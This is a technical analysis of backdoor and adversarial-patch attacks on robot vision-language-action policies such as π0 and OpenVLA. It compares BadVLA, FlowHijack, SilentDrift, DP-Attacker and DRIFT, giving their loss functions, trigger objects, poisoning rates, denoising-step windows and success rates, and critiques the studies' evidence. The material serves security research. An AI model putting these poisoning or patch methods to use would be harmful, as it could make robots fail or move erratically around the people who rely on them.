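BadVLA has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the part of the model that processes images, using a loss with two terms. One keeps the features of clean images close to those of an untouched copy of the model, and the other pushes the features of triggered images away from those of clean images. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part and trains the rest on clean data. The part that produces actions is never trained on the displaced features, so a triggered image leads to erratic movement. BadVLA has no malicious target action corresponding to $A^*$.

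On OpenVLA, the first stage reduced the cosine similarity between the features of clean and triggered images from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 98.3% with a block of pixels, 97.8% with a mug and 96.1% with a stick. Zhou, Tie and colleagues' ASR formula also lowers the score when clean success falls. In their ablation, removing the first loss's term that separates triggered images reduced average ASR to 1.2%. Removing the term that preserves clean features reduced it to 76.5%, and clean success fell to 74.2%, compared with 96.7% in the original model.

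An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0. They first trained the vision-language model to reduce the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features, then froze it and trained the action expert on clean demonstrations. As they describe it, the first stage has no term to preserve clean features. They also kept BadVLA's training settings, such as its learning rates, which Zhou, Tie and colleagues had chosen for other models.

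### Results on π0

The unpoisoned π0 completed 85.2% of the Long tasks, 95.8% of Goal, 98.8% of Object and 96.8% of Spatial. FlowHijack reduced clean success by 2.4–6.1 percentage points on Long and by at most 3.4 on the other suites. Its attack success rate (ASR) varied much more, as the table shows.

| Trigger | Attack | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pixel block | Adapted BadVLA | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
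| White pixel block | FlowHijack, fixed pose | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 88.9 |
| White pixel block | FlowHijack, offset | 86.7 | 93.1 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| Object state | Adapted BadVLA | 62.2 | 11.2 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| Object state | FlowHijack, fixed pose | 57.8 | 100 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Object state | FlowHijack, offset | 64.4 | 100 | 73.1 | 91.1 |
| Background item | Adapted BadVLA | 67.1 | 11.7 | 71.1 | 15.3 |
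| Background item | FlowHijack, fixed pose | 88.9 | 97.8 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Background item | FlowHijack, offset | 88.9 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |

Every method works with the white block trigger, and the adapted BadVLA is often the best. With the ordinary-looking triggers, FlowHijack does much better on Goal and Spatial. For example, an object-state trigger has very little effect on the BadVLA model on Goal, where it fails 11.2% of tasks with the trigger and 5.6% without it.

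On Object, however, the methods barely differ, and BadVLA has the highest ASR with a background item. The methods are also close on Long with an object-state trigger. Only the Goal and Spatial results fit An and colleagues' statement that BadVLA "fails catastrophically" with these triggers. BadVLA does do more harm to clean performance on Long, lowering it by 10.5–15.6 points.

Small differences in this table are unreliable. An and colleagues do not report how many episodes they ran, but most of FlowHijack's rates are multiples of 1/45 (64.4%, for example, is 29 out of 45). If each cell does represent 45 episodes, the uncertainty around 64.4% runs from about 50% to 77%, and the gap between 64.4% and 57.8% is only three episodes. An and colleagues also do not explain why the offset attack's result on Spatial with an object-state trigger is 91.1% here but 100% in the ablation, when the other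 seven figures for the same model are identical in the two tables.

### Why did the adapted BadVLA struggle?

An and colleagues suggest that using ordinary-looking triggers in BadVLA works against the vision-language model's training. An upside-down cup looks much like an upright one, and a good vision model treats such small differences as unimportant, but BadVLA has to force their features apart. A white block is easier to separate because it is the same conspicuous pattern in every image. FlowHijack trains the velocity directly and does not require the features to be far apart.

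This explanation fits the cup better than the background items. A plant added to a scene is a larger change than an overturned cup, and it resembles the mug that worked for BadVLA on OpenVLA. The explanation also doesn't account for BadVLA reaching 62–71% on Long and Object with the same kinds of trigger. New objects in those suites may confuse even an unpoisoned model, which would raise the failure rate of every method. Zhou, Tie and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA and found that adding the trigger lowered the unpoisoned model's score by at most 3.4 points. An and colleagues report no such test of the original π0. Their closest comparison is their model without the backdoor loss, whose ASR of 0% would rule out this possibility if the figure were reliable.

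The adaptation may also be responsible, because it omits the term that preserved clean features. In the original ablation, removing that term hurt Long the most, reducing clean success to 38.3% and ASR to 40.3%. Performance on Long also drops on π0, but by less.

Other researchers' results with BadVLA on flow-matching policies are also mixed. Guo and colleagues obtained high success rates on π0 in simulation. On SmolVLA, Syeda and Elmahallawy used a visual patch as the trigger and obtained success rates of 82% on a pick-and-place dataset but only 38% on a sorting dataset. Their percentages are not comparable with An and colleagues' because they scored single frames instead of whole episodes. Still, the gap between the two datasets shows that even a conspicuous trigger does not guarantee success.

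BadVLA can also fail on the kind of model it was designed for. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *ATAAT* for an attacker who can only poison data, and this version achieved the attacker's goal 13.1% of the time on OpenVLA's Spatial tasks. They attribute the low rate to gradient conflict, in which updates from clean and poisoned examples point in opposing directions and partly cancel. BadVLA normally avoids this by training in separate stages, which a data-only attacker cannot arrange. FlowHijack adds its losses together, so it might face the same conflict, but An and colleagues did not measure it.

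### What counts as an upside-down cup?

An and colleagues varied the cup's size, position and state on the Goal tasks to test how precisely the network had learned its trigger. ASR stayed above 95% with the cup at half or double its original size, and was at least 95% in all three positions they tried. It fell to 21% at 1% of the original size. They interpret these results as a sign that the network recognises the cup as an object and has not just memorised pixels, but the drop may have occurred because a cup that small is too hard to see.

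Changing the cup's state is a better test of what the network has learned. With the cup upright or on its side, the failure rate was around 10%, so the network had learned to distinguish an upside-down cup from the same cup in other states. However, all these tests used the suite where the attack already worked every time, not Long or Object, where the upside-down cup or a similar trigger often failed to stop the robot even under the original conditions.

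### Is the special objective necessary?

An and colleagues did not compare FlowHijack with data-only poisoning, the simplest alternative. In SilentDrift, a data-only attack, Xu and colleagues altered one demonstration per task, or 2% of the data, so that the arm drifted smoothly off course as it approached an object. With a small coloured patch as the trigger, average ASR on π0 was 92.7%, and clean success fell only from 93.2% to 92.4%. Xu and colleagues calculated ASR relative to clean success, as Tae and Lee do.

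So a visible patch can work on π0 with ordinary training, as State Backdoor's starting posture does. It is unknown whether an upside-down cup would too, and FlowHijack's objective may be most useful for triggers like that. Poisoning at this low rate is also not reliable on every model. SilentDrift never succeeded when Syeda and Elmahallawy tried it on SmolVLA, again with 2% poisoned data.

FlowHijack used a higher poisoning rate of 10%, or five of the 50 demonstrations for each task. The model may have been trained on more poisoned data than that, because the published algorithm lists the poisoning rate as an input but never uses it, and computes the backdoor loss on a triggered copy of every example in each batch. If the code does the same, the results do not show how well FlowHijack works with 10% poisoning.

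An and colleagues report results only for π0. They explain that other flow-matching VLAs were either unavailable or minor variants of π0, and they name other continuous-action models and diffusion policies as the next to test.

### Trials on real robots

An and colleagues also ran FlowHijack on a Franka robot arm in a mock office and a mock kitchen, with five tasks in each and ten demonstrations per task. They report that the backdoored models did well on normal tasks and "consistently fail when the trigger is present", but give no success rates or number of trials. In one of the two cases they describe of the offset attack, a white bag in the background made the gripper stop short of an ink bottle. In the other, putting the lid on a cup made the gripper miss the rim of a bowl and close on air.

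In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor on industrial arms, using a policy without flow matching. They modified five demonstrations, 10% of the total, and otherwise trained the policy as usual. The triggers were common workshop objects placed away from the task, and the attack was meant to make the arm drop an item while lifting it. Across two arms and two tasks, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with the trigger, and the robots completed 37 of 40 trials without it. Each combination of arm and task had only ten trials, so a result of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

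## How does an altered image misdirect a frozen policy?

An attacker who cannot change a policy's training or weights can still change the image that conditions every denoising step. A well-chosen change can make the policy produce a different action.

### The first attack on a diffusion policy

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, appear to have been the first to attack a diffusion policy with altered images. They attacked 20 trained policies released by Chi and colleagues, in simulated tasks such as lifting a cube and moving a can between bins. Attackers usually fool a neural network by following the gradient from its output back to the image. This is harder with a diffusion policy because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and the fresh noise at each step changes the result from run to run.

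Their method, DP-Attacker, skips the chain. It takes a good action, adds the amount of noise that belongs to a randomly chosen denoising step $k$, and has the network predict that noise from the altered image $o^+$. It then searches for the change to the image that makes the prediction worst:

$$\max_{o^+}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,\varepsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(A_k,o^+,k)-\varepsilon\big\rVert^2$$

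Here $A_k$ is the noisy action and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. This is the same loss that training lowers by changing the policy's weights. The attacker instead changes the image to raise it. Because $k$ can be any step, the attack window covers all of denoising.

The shortcut was faster than attacking the finished action and sometimes stronger. Against one cube-lifting policy, a version of the shortcut that aimed at a chosen bad action took about 1.3 seconds per image and cut the success rate from 100% to 2%. Working backwards from the finished action through a shortened eight-step chain took 5.8 seconds and cut it only to 24%. On a block-pushing task, the two approaches did equal damage, but the shortcut was faster.

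DP-Attacker can add faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range, or use a patch covering 4–5% of the image. Noise recomputed for every frame reduced one can-moving policy's success rate from 92% to 2%, and a single fixed noise pattern reduced it to 10%. Chen, Xue and Chen placed the patches on the simulated table as thin textured objects, with mixed results. One patch reduced a different can-moving policy's success rate from 98% to 16%, while another had no effect on a cube-lifting policy. In a tool-hanging task, DP-Attacker's patch reduced success from 86% to 2%, but a patch of random colours reduced it to 12%, so most of the drop came from having an unfamiliar object on the table.

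Chen, Xue and Chen attribute the weakness to the image encoder, the part of the network that converts an image into features. Across 1,000 images, they found that the attack shifted these features a lot in a policy it defeated and less in one that withstood it. The encoder uses no random noise, and its output feeds every denoising step, so later steps have no clean copy of the scene to correct earlier ones. But the measurement does not show that the encoder is more fragile than the rest of the policy. The image reaches the denoising network only through these features, so any successful attack on the image has to move them.

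Other researchers have since found the same weakness more widely. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) optimised one fixed perturbation for each of five methods of learning from demonstrations. The attacks cut average task success by at least 65% for every method, including Diffusion Policy, which was among the more resilient. Perturbations made for one method often worked on another. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) steered diffusion and flow-matching policies, including one on a real wheeled robot, by switching between patches in the camera stream.

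### Is π0 harder to fool?

One benchmark suggested that flow-matching VLAs might be sturdier than token-based ones. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance to the robot's actions, images, surroundings and instructions. Across all 17, π0 completed an average of about 63% of its tasks and OpenVLA about 34%. π0-FAST, which shares π0's vision-language model but outputs tokens, came only 5.1 percentage points behind π0.

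The comparison with π0-FAST is more informative than the one with OpenVLA, because OpenVLA differs from π0 in much more than how it produces actions. OpenVLA is also the weaker model without disturbances. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a clean success rate of 76.5% for OpenVLA on LIBERO, while π0 reached 96.0% in the benchmark. Under disturbance, π0 kept about 65% of its clean success rate and OpenVLA about 45%. The gap is still real but smaller than the raw averages suggest, and the result for π0-FAST implies that flow matching accounts for only a modest part of it.

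The benchmark disturbed images with random noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotations and shifts. A bad camera or a loose mounting causes this sort of damage, and none of it was designed to fool a particular model. Even here π0 was not always ahead. With a tenth of the pixels dead, it completed 20.8% of tasks and OpenVLA completed 21.6%. Tae and Lee cite the benchmark as evidence that π0 resists naive attacks and then call this robustness "largely illusory". The two findings are compatible, since a policy can tolerate random damage and still fail when an attacker computes the damage from its gradients.

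Earlier tests with optimised patches do support the idea that π0 is harder to attack. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, put patches covering about 5% of the image into both of π0's camera views. Its failure rate rose by 31 percentage points, compared with 62 for OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses two cameras. OpenVLA, which has one camera, failed every task. Xu, Koh and colleagues suggest that π0 is more resistant because the second view supplies extra information and because π0 was trained on wrist-camera images from the start, so its encoder depends less on how a robot arm looks from the outside.

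### Where to apply the loss

To compute a patch, an attacker needs a number that measures how much damage the current version does. In a VLA, the attacker can take that measurement at several points, because the image passes through an encoder, then the rest of the vision-language model, then (in π0) ten evaluations of the velocity field before the model outputs an action.

Wang and colleagues designed UADA to attack the final action that OpenVLA outputs. OpenVLA divides each action dimension into 256 bins, and neighbouring bins are so close together that pushing the model into the wrong one may hardly change the arm's movement. UADA therefore averages the bins, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and pushes this average towards the far end of the range. In simulation, its image patches made OpenVLA fail 99.8–100% of tasks. A simpler loss that only discouraged the correct bin did about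 as well. UADA had a clearer advantage when Wang and colleagues made the patch on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on another. On the Object tasks, it then caused 98.8% failure, compared with 60.8% for the simpler loss.

π0 has no bins, so Tae and Lee wrote their own version of UADA for it. Their version increases the squared difference between the finished chunks that π0 produces with and without the patch, and sends the gradient back through all ten denoising steps.

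**The image embedding.** EDPA, the attack by Xu, Koh and colleagues, computes its loss much earlier in the model, at the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a piece of an image or a word. EDPA pushes the embeddings of the patched image away from those of the clean image, and also disturbs how closely they match the words of the instruction. The loss doesn't measure which changes affect movement, so an embedding may shift a long way in a direction that the action expert ignores.

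**The velocity field.** DRIFT measures the change in velocity at the first denoising step. If $o$ is a clean observation and $o^+$ is the same observation with patch $p$ pasted in, the objective is

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{o,\varepsilon}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(\varepsilon,o^+,0)-v_\theta(\varepsilon,o,0)\big\rVert^2$$

Both evaluations start from pure noise, so they differ only in the patch. In the earlier example, a number started at −0.4 with a clean velocity of 1.0. A patch that lowers the velocity to 0.5 adds 0.25 to this objective, and one that reverses it to −1.0 adds 4.

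The velocity loss is close to the final-action loss. If π0 took a single full-length step, its finished chunk would be $\varepsilon+v_\theta(\varepsilon,o,0)$. The noise would cancel in the comparison, and DRIFT's objective would be exactly the squared difference between the two finished actions. One-step generation barely reduces π0's success on LIBERO, so DRIFT is in effect attacking a good approximation of the final action. Unlike the adapted UADA, it passes the gradient through one evaluation of the network instead of ten, so each round of optimisation takes much less computation.

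*One Patch, Many Policies*, a 2026 paper on physical patches, instead applies the loss to the action expert's last internal representation, just before it becomes an action. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also considers an attacker who has no gradients and sees only the actions the policy returns for each submitted image.

### One patch for many frames

Tae and Lee collected their pool of 696 wrist-camera frames by running the policy on the ten Spatial tasks, in episodes separate from those they later used for testing. Each round of optimisation draws frames from the pool, pastes in the current patch, and calculates how a small change to each patch pixel would affect the objective. It then adjusts the pixels to increase the objective, keeping their colours within the valid range. Over many rounds, changes that help across most frames accumulate, while changes that help in one frame and hurt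 in others tend to cancel.

For π0, the patch was 32×32 pixels, about 2% of the 224×224 wrist-camera image. Tae and Lee left the other camera view, the instruction and the joint readings unaltered. They tested the patch on all four suites, with 100 episodes per suite, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. π0.5 needed a 64×64 patch, about 8% of the image.

The table gives average ASR over the four suites and, in brackets, how much the patch changes the action on average. This second measure, normalised action discrepancy, comes from Wang and colleagues. It is 0% if the action is unchanged and 100% if every number in the action moves as far as its range allows.

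| Patch | Where the loss applies | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | No optimisation | 3.7% (3.6%) | 6.5% (2.7%) |
| UADA, adapted | Final action | 13.2% (4.3%) | 30.5% (3.9%) |
| EDPA | Image embedding | 25.3% (5.4%) | 1.5% (2.1%) |
| DRIFT | Velocity at the first step | 99.8% (8.5%) | 99.3% (20.0%) |

All patches for π0 were 32 pixels wide, except that EDPA used 64 pixels because its patches had no effect at 32. All patches for π0.5 were 64 pixels wide.

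DRIFT's lead is too large to be due to chance, and it held on suites not used to make the patch. On π0, its ASR was at least 99.6% in each of the four suites. The result also weakens the idea that a second camera protects a policy, because π0 failed even though its main camera view was clean.

The scores of the other two attacks are less certain. Tae and Lee reimplemented both and gave every method 500 rounds of optimisation, which isolates the effect of the loss. But Xu, Koh and colleagues had used up to 50,000 rounds for EDPA and attacked both cameras. Their result on π0 is equivalent to an ASR of about 37% under DRIFT's formula, somewhat above the 25.3% in the table but still far below DRIFT's score.

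On the Spatial tasks, UADA's mean ASR against π0.5 was 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points across the three seeds. Those figures are possible only if one patch broke nearly every task and the other two broke almost none. Optimising a loss on the final action can therefore sometimes produce a highly effective patch against a flow-matching policy. With this amount of optimisation it usually did not, whereas DRIFT's loss produced one almost every time.

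### A gripper that closes on nothing

Tae and Lee compared clean and patched runs of π0 on five Spatial tasks, starting each pair from the same position. Without the patch, the gripper stayed open until it reached the bowl and first closed at around step 46. With the patch, it closed within the first seven control steps in all five runs, and on average before the fourth. The robot replans after every five actions, so the first or second action chunk was already wrong.

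They call this a "phantom grasp". The arm travelled about 41 cm on average, further than in the clean runs, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. Closing the gripper early was only part of the failure, since an arm that never gets near the object would fail with an open gripper too. Replanning did not help because the patch was in every new image.

DRIFT's objective does not single out the gripper. A possible explanation is that the gripper command is usually at one of two extremes, fully open or fully closed, so flipping it easily produces a large squared difference. The size of the measured changes is consistent with this. With seven numbers per action, completely reversing the gripper command alone would give a discrepancy of one seventh, or 14%, and DRIFT's average on π0 was 8.5%. Tae and Lee do not break this figure down by dimension, so the explanation remains untested.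 Five runs on one suite also cannot establish that every failure follows this pattern.

They also examined π0's attention weights during one of these tasks, which measure how much information each word of the instruction draws from each part of the image. For the word "bowl", the region under the patch received 1.7% of the attention in a clean run and 28–33% in the first three steps of the failed run with the patch in place. If the model spread its attention evenly, the region would receive 3.5%.

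This happens before denoising starts, in the part of the model that processes the image and the instruction. DRIFT computes its loss on the velocity field, but its patch works by corrupting the conditioning, much as DP-Attacker's perturbations displaced the encoder's features. The velocity loss probably helps by steering the optimiser towards changes in the conditioning that alter the movement. However, the attention figures come from a single task, and a conspicuous patch might attract attention without that causing the failure. Restoring normal attention while leaving the patch in view could test whether the shift in attention is the cause.

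### How strong must the patch be?

In a further experiment, Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel of the patch could change from its starting colour, which was a uniform grey in the main tests. The attack success rate was at most 8.2% with a limit of 5% of the full colour range, and 97% with a limit of 10%. A patch restricted to shades of grey could also reach 100%, but needed about twice the colour range.

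Tae and Lee interpret this as a threshold below which the patch cannot derail the denoising. Part of the sharpness may come from the measure. An episode either succeeds or fails, so steadily growing errors in the arm's movements can show up as a sudden jump in failures once the gripper begins to miss the object. A plot of action discrepancy against the limit would show whether the policy's output also jumps. A low limit reduces the contrast of the pattern within the square but does not make the patch invisible, because the square still covers part of the gripper.

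### Does a patch work on another model?

The 32-pixel DRIFT patch optimised for π0 had an average attack success rate of 0.4% on π0.5, and a 64-pixel version reached 8.9%. A random 64-pixel patch scored 6.5% on π0.5, so hardly any of the effect of optimisation carried over. Transfer from π0.5 to π0 was better, at 24.7% on average and 41.4% on the Long tasks. Tae and Lee conclude that the two models share the weakness but that an attacker needs a separate patch for each.

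DRIFT's objective does not encourage transfer, whereas *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents universal patches intended to work across VLAs. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) has the same goal and applies its loss to the action expert. The smaller policies that Kalra and colleagues attacked also shared many weaknesses. DRIFT's poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that keeping a model's weights secret would protect it from patches in general.

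### From pasted pixels to a sticker

Tae and Lee describe their patch as a sticker, 2–3 cm across, that could be physically made and placed on the robot's gripper, but they tested it only by pasting pixels into simulated images. They report that strong JPEG compression stops most of the attacks outside the Long suite, which suggests that the small changes printing makes to a pattern could also weaken the attack.

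The body of the gripper is a sensible place for a sticker meant to fool a wrist camera, because the sticker moves with the camera and stays in roughly the same place in the image. A sticker on the fingers would shift as they open and close, and DRIFT's optimisation did not include such movements. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Patch* that a flat patch lying in the scene affects a wrist camera less because it shrinks and distorts as the arm moves. They used a textured three-dimensional object instead, but they tested it on a policy that had learned by trial and error and does not generate actions by denoising.

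The best available indication of how much printing weakens an attack comes from UADA. Its patch caused failure rates of up to 100% in simulation, but when Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials on a real arm with a fixed camera, it succeeded in just over 43% of them. They had varied the patch's angle and shape during optimisation to prepare it for real conditions. Because OpenVLA is a different kind of model, the drop does not predict a figure for DRIFT, but it makes 99.8% unlikely for a printed version of DRIFT's patch.

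## Which denoising steps does each attack need to target?

FlowHijack (An et al.) and DRIFT (Tae and Lee) each vary the attack window while keeping the rest of the method fixed. FlowHijack draws flow times from a continuous range that starts at $\tau=0$, whereas DRIFT sums its loss over the first $M$ denoising steps. Since step $k$ of π0's sampler starts at $\tau=k/10$, a range from 0 to 0.2 includes the starts of steps 0, 1 and 2, which are the steps DRIFT covers when $M=3$.

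All figures in the table are percentages, and a dash marks a window with no reported result. The FlowHijack results come from the offset attack on the Goal tasks.

| Steps in the window | Range of τ | FlowHijack: clean success | FlowHijack: ASR on Goal | DRIFT: ASR on Goal | DRIFT: average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | – | – | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 0–1 | 0 to 0.1 | 95.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
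| 0–2 | 0 to 0.2 | 95.3 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 77.5 |
| 0–4 | 0 to 0.4 | 97.8 | 100 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| 0–6 | 0 to 0.6 | 97.5 | 100 | – | – |
| 0–8 | 0 to 0.8 | 96.6 | 100 | – | – |
| 0–9 | All steps | – | – | – | 14.9 |

Widening the window strengthens the backdoor and weakens the patch. The different ASR formulas hardly affect this comparison, since FlowHijack's two lowest scores would be about 20% and 55% under DRIFT's formula. On the Goal tasks, the two attacks score almost the same when the window covers steps 0 to 2, and their scores differ more when it is narrower or wider.

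DRIFT's scores for the wider windows vary greatly between random seeds. On Goal, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.5 points for one step, 27.7 for three and 19.3 for five, so the small rise in score from three steps to five means little. A wide window can evidently produce a good patch, but not reliably. The 14.9% for all ten steps comes from a supplementary test for which Tae and Lee do not name the task suite. In that test, three steps scored 92% and five scored 77%. Scores decline with wider windows across the experiments, but the size of the decline varies.

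An and colleagues report one result per window and don't give the number of episodes or any repeated training runs. The jump from 23.9% to 100% is probably too large to be due to chance. Their argument for stopping at 0.4 is weaker. They say wider windows begin to interfere with normal behaviour, citing a drop in clean success from 97.8% to 96.6%. But the two narrowest windows had the lowest clean success, and clean success varied by only 2.5 points across all windows. The data support a minimum width between 0.2 and 0.4, and don't clearly show that wider windows reduce clean success.

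An and colleagues did not train a backdoor at $\tau=0$ alone, so the table has no exact counterpart to DRIFT's best setting. Every FlowHijack window also starts at zero, so the experiment varied the window's width but never its position. The results therefore don't show whether a window from 0.5 to 0.9 would work at all.

Backdoors in image generators suggest that different attacks can disturb different denoising steps. *Backdoor Sentinel*, a 2026 paper on detecting these backdoors, found that most of the attacks it examined disturb the early steps. It also describes an attack, with a success rate of about 93%, whose disturbance is slight at first and becomes pronounced only in the middle or later steps.

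### One early step is enough, but it need not be the first

Tae and Lee also optimised patches against a single step $k$ at a time. A patch optimised against any one step from $k=0$ to $k=5$ broke nearly every task, but from $k=6$ onwards the attack success rate was close to zero. The change in velocity that the optimiser achieved followed the same pattern and was largest for the earliest steps.

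Targeting the first denoising step is sufficient, but this test does not show that the first step is more vulnerable than the next five. All six scores are too close to 100% to reveal a difference. A smaller patch or a tighter limit on its colours might reveal one.

The test also makes the results for wider windows more surprising. Targeting step 0, 1 or 2 alone works, yet a loss that sums all three does worse than any one of them. Because each step works alone, the problem must come from optimising for all three at once, which Tae and Lee attribute to gradient conflict.

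Attacking step 5 also involves running steps 0 to 4 with the patched image. The loss compares the resulting velocity at step 5 with that of a fully clean run, and its gradient flows back through all the earlier steps. A patch optimised this way can succeed by disturbing those earlier steps, so its success does not show that step 5 itself is vulnerable.

Attacks that target a late step seem to fail because their losses guide the optimiser poorly, not because late steps are safe from a bad image. A loss at step 9 reflects everything the patch does from step 0 onwards, but optimising it still fails to find a damaging patch, even though such patches exist. The adapted UADA, whose loss applies to the finished action, had the same difficulty.

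The division between early and late steps fits the usual description of denoising as coarse planning followed by refinement. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) builds a two-step sampler on that idea. The first step covers the first 0.7 of flow time and produces a rough action, and the second covers the last 0.3 and restores the detail. The model is trained for that schedule, so 0.7 is a design choice rather than evidence of a natural boundary. DRIFT's boundary falls between 0.5 and 0.6.

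Tae and Lee give two reasons for choosing $k=0$ from the six steps that work. An error there has the most remaining steps in which to grow, and the loss takes the least compute, because reaching step $k$ means running the $k$ steps before it. They say this reduces compute tenfold compared with attacking the full trajectory. That is right for the action expert but too high for the whole model, which has to encode the image once in either case. *MambaAct* (2026) measured ten denoising steps as 70.1% of π0.5's total running time, so running one step instead of ten would make a forward pass about 2.7 times faster.

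### The altered image reaches every step

For every attack in the table, the window limits only which denoising steps the loss covers, and the trigger or patch still conditions all ten steps when the robot runs. Tae and Lee describe DRIFT as perturbing the velocity field at only the first step, after which the error cascades. But the patch that scored 99.8% was also in the image for steps 1 to 9, and could push the action off course at each of them. Yin and colleagues argue that further denoising follows such a disturbance instead of correcting it. An attack can therefore succeed without any early error growing, so DRIFT's 99.8% does not by itself show that the error cascades.

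With FlowHijack's window at 0.1, the network receives the trigger at every step, but the backdoor loss has trained it to respond maliciously only up to the start of step 1. From step 2 on, it may continue towards the malicious action or return to the normal one. The same uncertainty applies to steps 5 to 9 in the standard version, where the 100% ASR shows only that those steps don't prevent the task from failing.

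### Do early errors grow?

An and colleagues call the growth of early errors through the solver "early injection, full-path amplification", and Tae and Lee explain DRIFT the same way. But whether an early error grows, persists or vanishes depends on the velocity field, as the earlier worked example showed.

*Ground Your Steps* (2026) analyses the field that a perfectly trained policy would have. For a partly denoised chunk $x$ and observation $o$, it can be written as

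$$v(x,o,\tau)=\frac{m(x,o,\tau)-x}{1-\tau}$$

where $m$ is the average of all the finished chunks that $x$ might still become. The field always points from the current position towards that average.

If $x$ is displaced slightly and $m$ stays where it was, the field still points to the same destination, so the error shrinks. The error grows only if $m$ moves further than $x$ did. This cannot happen at $\tau=0$, because $x$ is still pure noise and $m$ does not depend on it. Later, $x$ has begun to resemble a particular action. If the robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a small displacement may then shift the average $m$ from one route to the other.

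*Ground Your Steps* places the growth of small errors late in flow time. It adds that a steep field alone does not make errors grow, because a field can change rapidly with position and still pull neighbouring paths together. *Dense-Jump Flow Matching with Non-Uniform Time Scheduling for Robotic Policies* (2025) similarly argues that extra denoising steps often make a policy worse because they take the action chunk more often through regions where the velocity changes extremely fast. The solver's step size could also matter, and *One Trajectory, Two Requirements* (2026) examines whether local stability limits how few steps a frozen policy can use.

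*FlowStride* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, shows that one step of the perfect field from any flow time to the end lands exactly on $m$, which limits amplification. The tenth step of π0's sampler is such a step, so an error made at step 0 can affect the finished chunk only if it changes the average that the last step lands on. When the scene allows just one sensible action, the average never changes and the error disappears. LIBERO seems close to that case, given how well π0 performs there with a single denoising step. A real network is not a perfect field, though, and could behave differently once an error has given it an unfamiliar input.

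Tae and Lee tested the claim by showing the policy the patch at one denoising step and a clean image at all the others. They measured how far the velocity deviated from that in a clean run. After an early injection, the deviation shrank and then grew again about threefold, even though every later step had a clean image. Injecting the patch at $k=2$ or 3, rather than at $k=0$, caused the largest immediate deviation, but the deviations from these later injections did not grow more strongly afterwards.

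The deviation shrinks first and grows later, which is the order the theory allows. But a larger deviation in velocity doesn't necessarily mean a larger error in the action, because correcting an error also takes a different velocity. In the earlier example, a number that had fallen 0.05 behind needed a velocity of about 1.06 instead of 1.0 to arrive on target. A network that left the whole correction to the last step would need an extra 0.5. Its velocity would deviate more and more from the clean run while the final error went to zero. The threefold regrowth could therefore reflect either correction or a real cascade. Tae and Lee don't compare the finished chunks, which would distinguish the two, or run tasks with the patch present at one step, which would show whether the remaining error matters.

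Theoretical bounds leave the matter open too. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, motivate an attack on π0.5 with a bound that permits errors to multiply from step to step. *FlowStride* derives a bound of this sort for a change in the observation that lasts through all the steps, with the starting noise held fixed. Suppose the velocity changes by at most $L_A$ for each unit of change in the chunk, and by at most $L_z$ for each unit of change in the encoded observation. The finished chunk then changes by at most

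$$L_z\,\frac{e^{L_A}-1}{L_A}$$

for each unit of change in the encoded observation. With $L_A=1$ this is about 1.7 times $L_z$, and with $L_A=5$ about 29 times. These are ceilings, and a field that pulls paths together can stay far below them.

FlowHijack's ablation does not fit easily with the amplification account. If the solver reliably turned a small early error into a large one, redirecting the first tenth of flow time should be enough, but that backdoor made the robot fail only 23.9% of the time. An and colleagues argue that such a narrow window never teaches the network the malicious velocities. They did not measure the velocity at $\tau=0$ in that model, so it is unclear whether the backdoor failed to form or later steps undid it.

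## Why does a patch need one step and a backdoor many?

A patched image conditions all ten denoising steps, so an attacker whose loss covers every step must find one patch that disturbs ten different velocities. Tae and Lee argue that these ten goals conflict, because a pixel change that disturbs the velocity at one step may reduce the disturbance at another. A backdoor attacker changes the network's weights instead. The network receives the flow time as an input, so it can learn a different response for each step.

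### How the gradients of a patch conflict

The gradient used to optimise a patch has one entry for each colour value, so for a 32×32 patch it has 3,072 entries. A loss that covers several steps is a sum with one term per step, so its gradient is the sum of the steps' gradients.

Tae and Lee compared these gradients by cosine similarity, which is negative when two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The first step's gradient was similar to those of the next few steps, but less similar to those of later steps. The cosine similarity between the first and last steps' gradients was about −0.35.

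Suppose both of those gradients have length 1. Their sum has length

$$\lVert g_0+g_9\rVert=\sqrt{1+1+2(-0.35)}=\sqrt{1.3}\approx 1.14$$

Two gradients in full agreement would have a sum of length 2, so the conflict leaves 57% of the combined length. Tae and Lee call this fraction the survival ratio, and define it for any set of steps $S$ as

$$R(S)=\frac{\lVert\sum_{k\in S} g_k\rVert}{\sum_{k\in S}\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

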